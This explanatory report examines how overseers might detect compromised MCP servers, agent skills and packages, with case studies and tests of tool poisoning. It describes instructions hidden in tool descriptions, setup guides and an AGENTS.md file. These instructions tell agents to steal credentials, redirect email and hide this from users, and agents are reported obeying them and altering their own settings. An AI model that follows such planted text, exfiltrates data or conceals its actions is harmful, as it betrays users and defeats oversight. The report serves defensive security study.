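# Human detection of compromised tools and supply-chain attacks in AI agent systems

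## How an AI agent gets its tools and where a person can check them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that sends an email or runs a command. Organisations that use agents seldom write every tool themselves. They install tools from public sites, along with other people's code and instruction files. An attacker can build any of these components to be malicious or alter an existing one later. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a component that the victim obtained from someone else.

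Software can screen for compromised components, but people still choose what to install, allow or refuse the agent's actions, watch it work and read its records afterwards. A person in any of these roles is an overseer. What overseers can notice depends first on what the agent's software shows them and when, so this section begins with how a tool gets from its author to the agent.

### The parts of the toolchain

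Suppose an employee at a furniture shop wants to tell a customer that her delivery has moved to Friday. A language model without tools can draft the message, but the employee has to paste it into an email and send it. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes this arrangement as the user becoming the model's hands. With an email tool, the model can send the message itself. The email tool is one part of a larger system that also includes the language model, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), a joint publication by security agencies of five countries.

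Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The employee types into an application called the host, which runs a client that manages the connections to MCP servers. An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools, such as the shop's email tool. About a year after MCP's launch, a single marketplace listed more than 18,000 servers, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

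Each server supplies a definition of every tool it offers. For the shop, this might consist of the name "send_email", a sentence explaining that the tool sends a message from the shop's account, and a list of inputs: recipient, subject, body. The explanatory sentence is the tool description. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the standard that covers this part, defines the field as a human-readable account of what the tool does. The model also uses this text to select tools, so a description can steer the model as well as inform people. Most honest descriptions contain little detail. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 1,856 tools, of which 65.19% had a description that stated only the basic function and 7.00% had one with any security information. An overseer therefore learns little from a typical description,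 and its brevity is not a warning sign.

The server program usually comes as a package, a bundle of code with a version number. Most packages also install other packages they need, called dependencies, which the person installing them may never have heard of. A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent follows to do a task. The shop might add one on how to apologise for late deliveries and when to offer a discount. People install packages, servers and skills from public sites called registries.

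Noma Security, a company that sells protection for agents, argues that defenders can log the inputs and response of a tool call, but with a skill they can see only that the agent loaded it, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. If the agent later offers a strange discount, tracing the offer to one sentence of the skill is guesswork.

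### One email, step by step

Suppose an administrator at the shop installs the email server by clicking a link. The model receives nothing yet, but a server on the shop's own computer is an ordinary program that runs with the same privileges as the client, as Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, writes that before a one-click installation the client must show the exact command without truncation, warn of the danger and offer a way to cancel. He adds that users may still approve a malicious command. Even an attentive administrator sees only which package the command fetches, and would have to read the code to learn what it does. The administrator often hands over a key as well, because many servers need a long-lived credential for the service behind them, frequently from a configuration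 file (*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, 2025). A server that holds the shop's mail key could send mail without any agent asking it to.

When the client connects, it requests the list of tools and places the returned definitions in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. A second Trail of Bits article, *Jumping the line*, stresses that the full description reaches the model before anyone calls a tool, and so before any approval prompt could appear. Five of the seven clients that Huang and colleagues tested had no static check on this text. Some clients, including Cline and Anthropic's command-line program, display descriptions on a settings page during setup, but the text is no longer visible once work begins.

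When the employee types the request, the model receives it together with the tool descriptions from every connected server, including those unrelated to email. It then selects a tool and fills in the recipient, subject and body. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The employee may see the name of the selected tool, but seldom sees the alternatives or the text that led the model to choose it.

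The client may then pause and show an approval prompt, which asks the overseer to allow or refuse this one action. The Model Context Protocol recommends these prompts and recommends showing the tool's inputs before the call, but it requires neither, using "should" for both and "must" for binding rules. Some programming tools let users turn on automatic execution instead. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline display every input in their prompts, but a long value runs past the edge of the dialog, so the user has to scroll sideways to read it. In the shop's case, the recipient's address would probably fit, but an unexpected extra input at the end of a long line might not.

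An approval prompt could also show the labels that servers attach to their tools, which can mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in a March post that no client displayed these labels in approval prompts. Displaying them would help only with servers the shop already trusts, because a malicious author can label a tool read-only even if it deletes data.

Once the employee approves, the client passes the inputs to the server. The standard doesn't give the model or the employee a view of what happens inside the server, which might send the message as requested and also send a copy to a stranger. A tool can also stop midway and ask the user for a confirmation or a missing value, as described in the announcement of the standard's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server writes that question, so an overseer who relies on it for reassurance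 is trusting a server that may be compromised.

The server returns a short text, perhaps "Email sent", which enters the model's context. The host may show the employee all of this text, a shortened version or nothing. The text is the server's own report of what it did, and it can also contain instructions to the model. The model then writes in its final answer that the customer now knows about Friday. It would write the same answer if the server had also copied the email to a stranger, because the server's report is its only information about what happened.

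Tool descriptions, long inputs and full results reach the model, but the person sees a shortened version or nothing. A better display could close that gap, but it would not reveal the server's internal behaviour, which is hidden from both the person and the model. To see that, someone has to inspect the code, record the program's network traffic, or check for effects outside the agent, starting with the mail account's sent folder.

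### How a component goes bad

In the simplest case, the attacker writes a server that is malicious from the start. It does its advertised job, such as sending email, and gains users while also doing something else they don't know about. An attacker who wants users faster can publish under a lookalike name, which *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, calls tool squatting. This can work even if no person misreads the name. The United States National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that some systems look up tool names in public registries automatically, and that attackers have used colliding names to get their own code loaded. Under the MCP standard, tool names should be unique within a server, but tools on different servers may share a name.

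Checking the publisher's reputation helps against lookalikes but not against a hijacked publisher account, where an attacker takes over an honest developer's login and releases a new version under the trusted name. The check also fails against a compromised dependency, because the server's author is honest and their own code is clean, but the server pulls in a package that contains harmful code. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) counts training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services in the AI supply chain, and any of them may contain a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

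A tool's description can compromise an agent even when the tool contains no harmful code. *MCP Security Notification* (2025), from Invariant Labs, which sells security products for agents, introduced the term "tool poisoning" for instructions to the model that an attacker places in a tool's description. The instructions may concern a different tool. In one of the company's demonstrations, the description of a tool for adding numbers caused the agent to redirect messages that it sent through a trusted email tool. A review of the email server alone could therefore find nothing wrong while messages were still being redirected. A person who reads the poisoned description may also miss the instructions, because attackers can hide text with invisible characters, a technique listed in the threat catalogue *MCP-38* (2026).

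An author or intruder can make a harmless component malicious after someone has reviewed and approved it, as happened with the postmark-mcp email package. Practitioners often call this a rug pull. The NSA writes that a server that is already connected can often gain new capabilities or new access to data without fresh approval, and that users frequently do not know. Some installations are exposed to such changes because they request the latest version each time the agent loads. A server that runs on someone else's machine is even more exposed, because its operator can change the code or the description without publishing a new package. Noma's researchers consider skills less exposed, according to Help Net Security, since most are static files that a person has to update by hand.

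These categories overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. A hijacked account is how the attacker gets in, a poisoned description is where the attacker puts malicious text, and a change after approval is defined by when the tool was altered. One incident can involve all three, and two analysts may classify it differently, so their counts of attacks may not be comparable.

Prompt injection through ordinary content is a separate problem, though it can look the same on the screen. It happens when the agent reads material containing text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the shop, a customer's complaint could contain such text even if every installed component was uncompromised. Huang and colleagues class tool poisoning as a form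 of indirect prompt injection, which is right from the model's side because both arrive as text in the context.

A poisoned tool description is present before the task starts and returns in every session, so a person has time to read it, compare it with an earlier version and uninstall the server. A hostile complaint arrives while the agent is in use, so a review at installation could not have caught it. Harmful code differs from both because it can act without misleading the model.

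The risk of each component also depends on the others. An attacker can steal data from an agent that can read private data, encounter untrusted text and send messages outside, even if each tool passes inspection by itself. Model Context Protocol cites the programmer Simon Willison, who named this combination the lethal trifecta, and concludes that risk is a property of the whole session. The shop's agent meets all three conditions once it can look up orders, read complaints and send replies.

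### Where a person could notice

An overseer might catch a compromised component at six points. Watching an agent live and auditing it later both rely on the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results.

| Checking point | Evidence within reach | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Install command, package name, publisher, credentials requested; code and descriptions for those who open them | Anything that changes later |
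| Update | Version number, code changes, the old description beside the new one | Silent changes on a remote server |
| Approval | Tool name and the inputs of one call | What the server does with those inputs |
| Live watching | The trace as it grows: calls, results and their order | The server's internal work; often the descriptions too |
| Output | The final answer, the sent folder, the customer's copy | Copies that left by another channel |
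| Later audit | Stored traces, network records, bills, complaints | Whatever nobody recorded |

A person is most likely to have nothing to check when tools are updated. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server should notify clients when its list of tools changes, but the notice goes to software and does not include what changed. Fetching the new list, comparing it with the old one and alerting a person are all left to the client. Trail of Bits recommends an alert for each new tool and each altered description. Such an alert covers only the text the server supplies, so it would miss a change to the server's code that left the description the same.

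A person watching an agent live can learn more from the inputs of each tool call than from the agent's commentary. In Invariant Labs' redirected-email demonstration, the other recipient appeared in the log only in the call's inputs, so an employee reading the conversation would have had to open the call to see the wrong address. When a server secretly copies mail, even the inputs are correct, and the first visible sign may be an unfamiliar address in the sent folder or an odd connection in the network records.

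A later audit depends on logs, but according to the NSA, many MCP implementations keep none or record only minimal operational data. The NSA says logs should include the exact inputs of every call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a digital fingerprint of each result. Reviewers can still miss an attack when the log is complete. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker compromises a minor tool of a purchasing agent and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the agent had permission to do all of this, the records look legitimate and detection comes late. In later guidance, Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends validating third-party tools, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and continuously monitoring and logging activity, which together cover most of the table.

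### Three rates

Measuring how well a reviewer performs at these points requires three numbers. The detection rate is the share of real compromises that the reviewer notices. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer flags. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are real compromises.

Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 components, of which 10 are compromised, a prevalence of 1%. With a detection rate of 80% the reviewer catches 8 and misses 2. With a false-alarm rate of 10% the reviewer also flags 99 of the 990 harmless components. That makes 107 alarms, of which 8 are real, or about 7%. The general rule is:

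share of alarms that are real = (detection rate × prevalence) ÷ (detection rate × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

With the same skill, the same reviewer's alarms would be right 47% of the time if 10% of tools were compromised, but less than 1% of the time if 0.1% were. An experiment in which half the tools are malicious can therefore measure a detection rate, but it is a poor guide to how often alarms would be right in an organization that might go years without encountering a compromised tool.

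The rates also depend on what counts as a case. Suppose a malicious server sends copies of 21 of the shop's emails to a stranger, and the employee notices only the last copy, after it has been sent. The detection rate is then 100% per compromised server and about 5% per email.

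## Reported attacks and how each was discovered

In September 2025, an MCP server for sending email began sending its developer a copy of every message, and a security company's software detected it. Researchers have since reported malicious skills on two registries, a server that becomes malicious after its third use, and an instruction file that a website can leave on a user's computer. As far as the published accounts show, a researcher or a scanning program detected each of these attacks first, even where users could see the evidence.

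### postmark-mcp

Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses, keeps the code of an official MCP server on GitHub. Customers can use the server to let an agent send messages. Postmark says it had not published this server on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. A developer with no connection to the company copied the official code and uploaded it there under the same name, postmark-mcp. The first versions sent email properly. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that BCC'd every email to another address, so the developer received a copy and the other recipients saw no sign of it.

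As in the furniture shop example, neither an approval prompt nor the agent's report would have revealed the copying, but the email logs could have. The Hacker News (2025) relayed advice to search those logs for the developer's address, but few people would do that before hearing about the attack.

An administrator had a better chance of detecting postmark-mcp before installing it. Postmark tells customers to avoid any package that claims to come from the company but is missing from its official documentation, and postmark-mcp would have failed that check from its first day. Looking up the developer would have helped less. Koi, which discovered the attack, describes him as a software engineer who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. He also maintained 31 other packages on npm.

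Koi sells software that vets the packages and extensions employees install. Its risk engine flagged a change of behaviour in version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, and its researchers then read the code and found the added line. Koi writes that the engine caught the change immediately, but gives no time for the alert. The malicious version came out on 17 September, according to The Hacker News. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, so users had no public warning for about eight days. A public database of malicious packages listed postmark-mcp on 26 September (OSV's *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm, which prevented new installations but did not affect copies already running.

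The Hacker News reports that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September, two days before the malicious version. Koi and Postmark both describe an attacker who built up trust over 15 harmless versions, and Koi warns of tools that work well for months before they turn malicious. But if the reported dates are right, few users can have relied on the harmless versions for long, and the package's newness would have been a warning sign. The case is better evidence for checking who published a tool than for distrusting tools with a long record.

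Koi acknowledges that its estimate of the damage is a guess. The company assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, representing 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, which would include downloads of the harmless versions. Neither source reports how many organisations had their email copied.

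### The ClawHub skills

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on its user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps. Its users can add skills from ClawHub, a community registry. In early February 2026, Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then listed and judged 341 of them malicious, about 12%. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

In a typical skill, the attackers promised something ordinary, such as summaries of YouTube videos, and included professional-looking documentation. Under the heading "Prerequisites", they claimed that the skill would not work until the user installed another program. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not look inside. Mac users got a link to a page with a command to paste into their terminal, where users type commands to the computer. The program stole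 passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Cryptocurrency tools were the largest group, with 111 skills, but 17 skills were advertised as connecting the assistant to Gmail and other Google services, which a business like the furniture shop might well have wanted.

Unlike the postmark-mcp attack, this one was mostly visible. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) is a separate account of the same campaign by a team that keeps records of malicious packages. The team found its first malicious skill within minutes of looking. Many skills had the harmful command in plain text in the first paragraph of their main file. Some repeated the demand for the extra program in large warning boxes throughout 500 to 700 lines of documentation. A user browsing the registry could also have noticed odd listings. One account had published 354 of the 386 malicious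 skills the team counted, including 28 copies of an "auto-updater" whose names differed only in a random ending.

The team's list of warning signs includes several that need no programming knowledge:

- a demand to download a program before the skill will work;
- a password-protected archive;
- an urgent warning about a "required" tool;
- a newly created account;
- a misspelled name.

The researchers were looking for malware, however, while a user who wants a video summary is trying to get something working. Many legitimate programs also require installing another program first, so a prerequisite alone is weak evidence of malware. The account with 354 skills had almost 7,000 downloads when OpenSourceMalware wrote about it. Nobody knows how many of those downloads led to someone following the instructions.

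Koi began its search without a complaint or suspicious event to prompt it. The company tells the story in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw assistant used by its researcher Oren Yomtov. In this telling, Alex worried that nobody was vetting the skills it installed and told Yomtov, who agreed to an audit and validated every finding. The narration is partly a storytelling device, so it is poor evidence that an agent can become suspicious without prompting, but it does make clear that a person confirmed the results.

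Six of the 341 skills fell outside the main campaign. Three of these did not require an extra program, so refusing every prerequisite would not have stopped a user from installing them. Two of the three contained working code for searching a prediction market, but a command hidden around line 180 gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. The third posed as a weather tool and sent the assistant's configuration file, which can hold credentials, to an outside address.

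OpenSourceMalware dates the first malicious skill to 27 January, and its article was online by 2 February, so the campaign ran for less than a week before the first public warning. The team says it contacted the registry's administrators several times, but most of the skills were still available when it last updated the article. *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, from Snyk, another security vendor, describes a skill that posed as ClawHub's own management program. That skill was removed on 3 February, but a copy with a slightly different name remained active and had nearly 100 installations.

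Counts of malicious skills vary by company and date. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 among more than 10,700 listings. This was more than double its earlier count, but the share had fallen below 8% because the registry had grown so quickly. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads through human review in its own study of agent skills. Unit 42 reports that the security company Bitdefender found about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed to be malicious. These companies examined different sets of skills and may have used different criteria to separate dangerous skills from merely careless ones.

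Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that now offers Koi's product as its own. It returned to ClawHub after the registry added automated scanners, and between February and May 2026 it found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked. One hid a malicious command in a file padded to 22 MB, larger than many scanners will read. Another security company, JFrog, had disclosed this skill in March, but in mid-May users could still download it and ClawHub's audit page showed it as having passed.

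Another of the five, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokerages. It instructed the agent to fetch a list of products from the publisher's website and always use the referral links in that list, which could earn the publisher money. The publisher could change the list at any time without modifying the installed skill. The user saw these links in the agent's answers, where they looked like part of impartial advice. To recognise the problem, the user would have had to ask why the agent kept recommending the same products or check where the links led.

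### The cloned skills on skills.sh

In July 2026, the attacker in the third case used skills.sh, a public registry of skills owned by the cloud company Vercel, to spread lookalikes of the skills that accompany Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The first lookalikes were harmless copies. The fullest account is *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by the Zenity Labs researchers who discovered the campaign.

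On 2 July the attacker set up a GitHub organisation named after the real project, with "get" added in front, and copied the whole project into it. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July with their text unchanged. On 6 July the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the project, but left the skill files alone until 11 July, when the attacker added a poisoned setup guide in seven places. By then the skills already ranked eighth on the registry's 24-hour trending list.

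The main file of each skill still described legitimate work. Skills often consist of several linked files, and the agent opens each one only when it needs it. The attacker put the malicious command in the setup guide, which the agent would open if it had to install or start Paperclip. The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported version and steered the agent away from the real one. An agent that followed the guide downloaded a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords, keys and other credentials, sent what it found to the attacker and then deleted itself.

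Anyone who read only the main file before installing would have found nothing wrong, even after 11 July. The setup guide was readable, but the reader had to follow a reference to it and then recognise that a setup step fetched and ran unknown code. The extra "get" in the publisher's name was easier to see, though many real companies use the same prefix in their web addresses. After an infection, network records could show a connection to the attacker's lookalike domain. Someone who had reviewed the skill on 5 July could have found the new file by comparing the two versions, but would have needed a reason to look again.

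Zenity's researchers wanted more examples of malicious skills for a conference talk, so they ran a large batch of skills in isolation and recorded what each one did, a technique called detonation. Late on 1 August they spotted the Paperclip family, which was still on the trending list, and recorded it collecting credentials. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and the code behind them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, after the poisoned guide had been available for three weeks.

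The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code, with a version of the same credential-stealing program. Zenity reports that the first, on 13 July, was spotted in under two hours, and the second, on 20 July, within an hour. It credits Amazon Inspector, an automated scanning service, and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski. Because the attacker and purpose were the same, the difference between hours for the packages and weeks for the skills probably reflects how closely people and scanners watch each registry. The form of the attack may also have mattered, because the packages contained the harmful program itself, while the skills contained written instructions to fetch it. Despite the quick discovery, PyPI recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July.

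By 2 August, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip family. That figure is the total for several related skills, so one user could account for many installs. Zenity says it does not know how many people the attack affected. The install counter was also a poor guide to safety. On 5 July it already showed 2,264 installs for one skill from a three-day-old organisation, and Zenity does not explain where they came from.

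The campaign was probably not isolated. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, along with hundreds of empty package names that someone seemed to be holding for later attacks. It adds that removing a skill from the registry does not remove it from computers where it is already installed.

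### Deadbugz and the Downloads folder

Two smaller cases involved other ways of delivering a malicious component. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an attacker who tried to get a malicious MCP server into other people's software projects. In 74 minutes on 10 August 2026, one GitHub account sent unrelated projects 23 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainer can accept or reject. Most would have added the server to a project's list of tools, so anyone using the project's configuration would connect to it.

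The server formatted and summarised text normally for the first three tool calls. Its tool descriptions and prompts then changed to include instructions for the agent to look for passwords and keys on the user's computer and hide this from the user. A person who tried the server once or twice before approving it would have seen only the harmless version, but the switch was visible in the source code, which the attacker had published. A maintainer could also have noticed that the pull requests came from a stranger and added an unfamiliar remote server or, in four of them, a script in a hidden folder.

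When Fogel's company, Pillar Security, reviewed the 23 pull requests, none had been merged, 19 had been closed and four were still open. Fogel doesn't say why the 19 were closed, so the 83% closure rate may overstate how often people detected the attack. Some maintainers may have recognised the danger, others may have rejected an unwanted change, and the attacker may have withdrawn some requests. Rejecting unexplained changes from strangers would have protected a project even if the maintainer didn't recognise the attack. Pillar published its findings on 12 August, two days after the pull requests, without saying what drew its attention to them.

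The second case began on a computer belonging to a customer of Forever Security, which sells device protection. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), Forever's software stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, an npm package from a known malicious campaign. Such blocks are routine, but the researchers became curious about this one because the instruction to install the package had come from a text file in the user's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

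The file was named AGENTS.md, the usual name for a file of instructions to coding agents. Some agents automatically read a file with this name when a user starts them in its folder. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval, and although an operating system may ask for confirmation before running a downloaded program, it has no reason to do so for plain text. In Forever's tests, OpenAI's coding agent Codex followed the file in more than 90% of attempts. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that Codex changed its own settings and installed the package before starting on the user's task. The changed settings applied to every later Codex session on the computer, whichever folder the user opened.

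The user could have seen the file, but its 13 KB of text resembled ordinary engineering guidelines. An unfamiliar server in Codex's settings would have been a clearer sign to someone who knew what belonged there. Forever recommends checking both places and not starting agents in the Downloads folder. The discovery depended on the software recognising the package, which it could do because others had already identified the campaign. By then, the campaign had run for about two years. If the file had named a new package, this signal would have been missing.

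### The cases compared

The comparison below lists the attacker's PyPI packages separately from the skills on skills.sh because different people found them. "Not reported" means the published accounts don't include that information.

| Case | Bad component and what changed | What a user could have seen | Who noticed | Signal | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | MCP server package; an update added one line | Unofficial publisher; extra copies in email logs | Koi | Automated flag on changed behaviour, then a reading of the code | Time of first alert not reported; 8 days to public warning |
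| ClawHub, January–February 2026 | Skills, malicious from the start | Demand for an extra program; near-identical listings | Koi and OpenSourceMalware, separately | Deliberate search of the registry | Under a week to public warning |
| skills.sh, July–August 2026 | Copied skills; a poisoned setup guide added later | Lookalike publisher; the guide, if opened | Zenity Labs | Credential theft during test runs | 3 weeks |
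| PyPI packages by the same attacker, July 2026 | Packages, malicious from the start | Not reported | Amazon Inspector and Kamil Mańkowski | Not reported | Under 2 hours; under 1 hour |
| Deadbugz, August 2026 | Remote MCP server; its text to the agent changed after three calls | Unfamiliar server in a proposed change | Pillar Security | Not reported | 2 days to public warning |
| Downloads folder, October 2026 | Instruction file; no later change reported | Unexpected file; new server in the agent's settings | Forever Security's software | Attempt to install a known malicious package | Not reported |

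Several discoverers had evidence that an ordinary overseer lacks. Koi's engine could compare a new version of a package with the previous one, Zenity could watch which files a skill opened on an isolated computer, and Forever had a list of known malicious packages. None of the discoverers reports being alerted by anything the agent wrote to its user, so an overseer who relies on the agent's conversation would have missed the signals that exposed these attacks. An untrained person had the best chance of noticing the ClawHub attack, because the demand for an extra program was addressed to the user.

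The times in the last column do not all measure the same thing. For skills.sh, the time runs from the first poisoned skill to when researchers spotted it. For postmark-mcp and Deadbugz, it ends with a published article, which may have come days after the first alert. Users were not safe until later still, because they had to hear about the attack, remove the component and replace any stolen passwords. None of the reports records how long that took.

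A user can also discover an attack by noticing a side effect that the attacker did not intend. In 2024, a developer investigating slow logins found the xz backdoor, malicious code in a widely used compression library. This kind of discovery requires the attacker to make a mistake and the user to be curious enough to investigate. The published accounts of postmark-mcp mention no error or visible delay caused by the extra BCC recipient.

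### What case reports cannot show

The table includes only attacks that somebody found. Suppose ten servers were copying a company's email and a scanner caught two of them within a week. The published reports would cover only those two attacks, both found within a week, while the other eight servers kept running. The quietest attacks are the most likely to be missing, so the known cases probably make attacks look easier to notice than they are. Even the function-color campaign, which is in the record, went unnoticed for two years.

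The reports also leave out attacks that users stopped. An administrator who looks up postmark-mcp, finds that Postmark doesn't list it and installs something else has stopped an attack, but has little reason to write about it and may never learn that the package was malicious. Users may therefore notice some attacks even though none of them appear in the "Who noticed" column. To estimate their detection rate, a researcher would need to know how many people had a real chance to see the evidence and how many of them acted on it. None of the reports gives either number. Nor do they cover false alarms, such as the harmless packages that Koi's engine flagged before its researchers dismissed them.

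Koi, Zenity, Pillar, Forever, Snyk and Palo Alto Networks, which published reports on these attacks, all sell security products or services. They have the staff and software to search registries, and without them several of these attacks might still be unknown. But they gain customers when a threat seems large and their own product seems necessary. Koi's article on postmark-mcp ends by describing the Koi product that would have blocked it, and its article on ClawHub introduces a Koi scanner for skills. This incentive is a reason to be cautious about claims that only the seller can check, such as Koi's statement that its engine caught the postmark-mcp change at once. The core facts of that case have better support, because Postmark and OSV both describe the same email-copying code added in version 1.0.16. Several groups also discovered the ClawHub campaign separately, although Unit 42's account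 of it no longer counts as independent of Koi.

Companies that search with automated scanners will tend to report the attacks those scanners can find. A compromised tool that gives subtly bad advice, as money-radar did, is harder for a scanner to recognise than a program that collects passwords. The case reports may therefore overrepresent credential theft and include too few of the attacks that an attentive person would be best placed to notice.

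Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims. A download may come from a person, an automated system that rebuilds software every night, or a security scanner. One person may download the same package many times, and another may install it and never use it. The 1,643 downloads of postmark-mcp are also not comparable with the 1.7 million installs on skills.sh, because the first figure covers one package and the second adds up several linked skills. Downloading a ClawHub skill from the main campaign did no harm until the user or the agent also installed the fake prerequisite. Among these cases, only the Downloads-folder report starts from an identified customer's computer, where the software blocked the package.

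Koi's audit of ClawHub comes closest to measuring prevalence, because the company examined every listed skill. The reviewer in the earlier example had a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. At the 12% prevalence Koi found in early February, about 52% of that reviewer's alarms would have been correct. Two weeks later, with prevalence below 8%, about 40% would have been. Both calculations assume that Koi judged every skill correctly and that the reviewer picks skills at random from the whole registry. Real users choose by need, search ranking or popularity, and some of the malicious skills were among the most downloaded. Nearly all of the 341 malicious skills also used the same fake prerequisite, so whether a reviewer caught or missed most of them could have depended on recognising that one trick.

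## Tests of agents given tampered tools

In these tests, researchers tamper with the tools themselves, so they know about every attack, including those that would never have appeared in a case report. Most tests count how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. An overseer also needs to know whether the agent noticed the tampering and whether anything unusual appeared on the screen.

### Descriptions that work without a call

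Invariant Labs introduced tool poisoning in April 2025 with a demonstration on the coding agent Cursor. The researchers built a tool that added two numbers and accepted a side note as an extra input. They wrote instructions in the tool's description telling the model to put the contents of private files, including login keys, into the side note and to talk about arithmetic without mentioning the files. The agent sent the keys. Cursor had asked the user for approval first, but its prompt showed little more than the tool's name, and even the expanded view left out the stolen keys.

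In Invariant Labs' redirected-email demonstration, the poisoned description worked without the agent calling the adding tool, and messages went to the attacker even when the user had named a different recipient. The company points out that if an attacker inserted such an instruction after approval, the user's log might show only trusted tools.

Later that month, Trail of Bits demonstrated the same weakness, which it calls "line jumping". Its researchers used a tool description to claim falsely that the user's operating system required every command to begin with a certain prefix. The prefix opened the user's files to everyone with an account on the computer. The clients and models they tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix to commands run through other tools.

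An approval prompt could have shown that command in full, but the user would still have needed to know what the prefix did. Trail of Bits argues that people tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know well, so their approval becomes a formality, but it did not test this on users. Both sets of demonstrations show that the attack can work, but neither company reports how many attempts it made or how many failed.

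### An invoice agent that does nothing unusual

In June, Microsoft (2026) described a hypothetical example of the attack. A finance team builds an agent to answer questions about suppliers' invoices and connects it to an outside service that checks bank details. The team approves the service without a separate security review. A later update changes the description that the model reads, but not the service's name or visible summary. The new description includes an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the agent's next request.

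An analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent gathers the invoices, sends the summary with the request, and gets back a plausible confirmation. The analyst sees no sign of a problem in the answer. The agent had permission to read the invoices, and the outside service was on the approved list, so each step looks normal in the records. Microsoft warns that default settings may not raise an alert.

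Microsoft built this case to illustrate a pattern, and it involves no named victim (The Hacker News, 2026). Microsoft says attackers used these techniques against business agents in 2026, but it gives no example and reports no trial of the scenario on a model. It also sells the controls it recommends. The case still suggests that a reviewer could look for data the question doesn't require, such as thirty invoices for a question about one supplier. No single step looks wrong, so the reviewer has to compare the question with everything the agent fetched and sent.

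Microsoft recommends alerts for unusual searches, larger inputs and new destinations. An alert for new destinations might not help in this scenario, because the agent sent the data to a server that the team had already approved. The server then forwarded the data to the attacker, and the agent could not see this happen.

### How often models obey

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often poisoned tool descriptions work on models in *MCPTox*. They collected 353 genuine tools from 45 real MCP servers and built 1,348 test cases, which they drafted with language models and checked individually by hand. Each case paired an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. The researchers gave the model the poisoned description and the server's genuine tools, then recorded which tools it called and with what inputs. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool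 to carry out the harmful action. They counted a call to the poisoned tool as a failed attack, because an unfamiliar tool in the log would be easier to spot.

Across 20 model settings, all from 2025 or earlier, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which the researchers attribute to these models following instructions better. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in the small model Qwen3-8b raised the attacks' success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%.

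The most successful attacks altered an input to a call that the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, and worked 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that added an extra tool call to a related task worked 26.7% of the time. An overseer who checks only the tool's name would miss a changed recipient, because the name would still be the expected one.

The models almost never warned anyone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, but it explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had most often carried out the user's request and ignored the planted instruction. The user would have been safe that time but would not have learned of the attack, and the poisoned server would still have been connected for the next task.

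*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026) tested 18 models, several of them much newer. Both researchers work for Dynatrace, which sells software monitoring. They ran each model through 11 frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and through a direct connection. Every agent had access to an honest server, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate program stood in for the attacker's computer and recorded whatever reached it, so the researchers could tell an attempted theft from a completed one.

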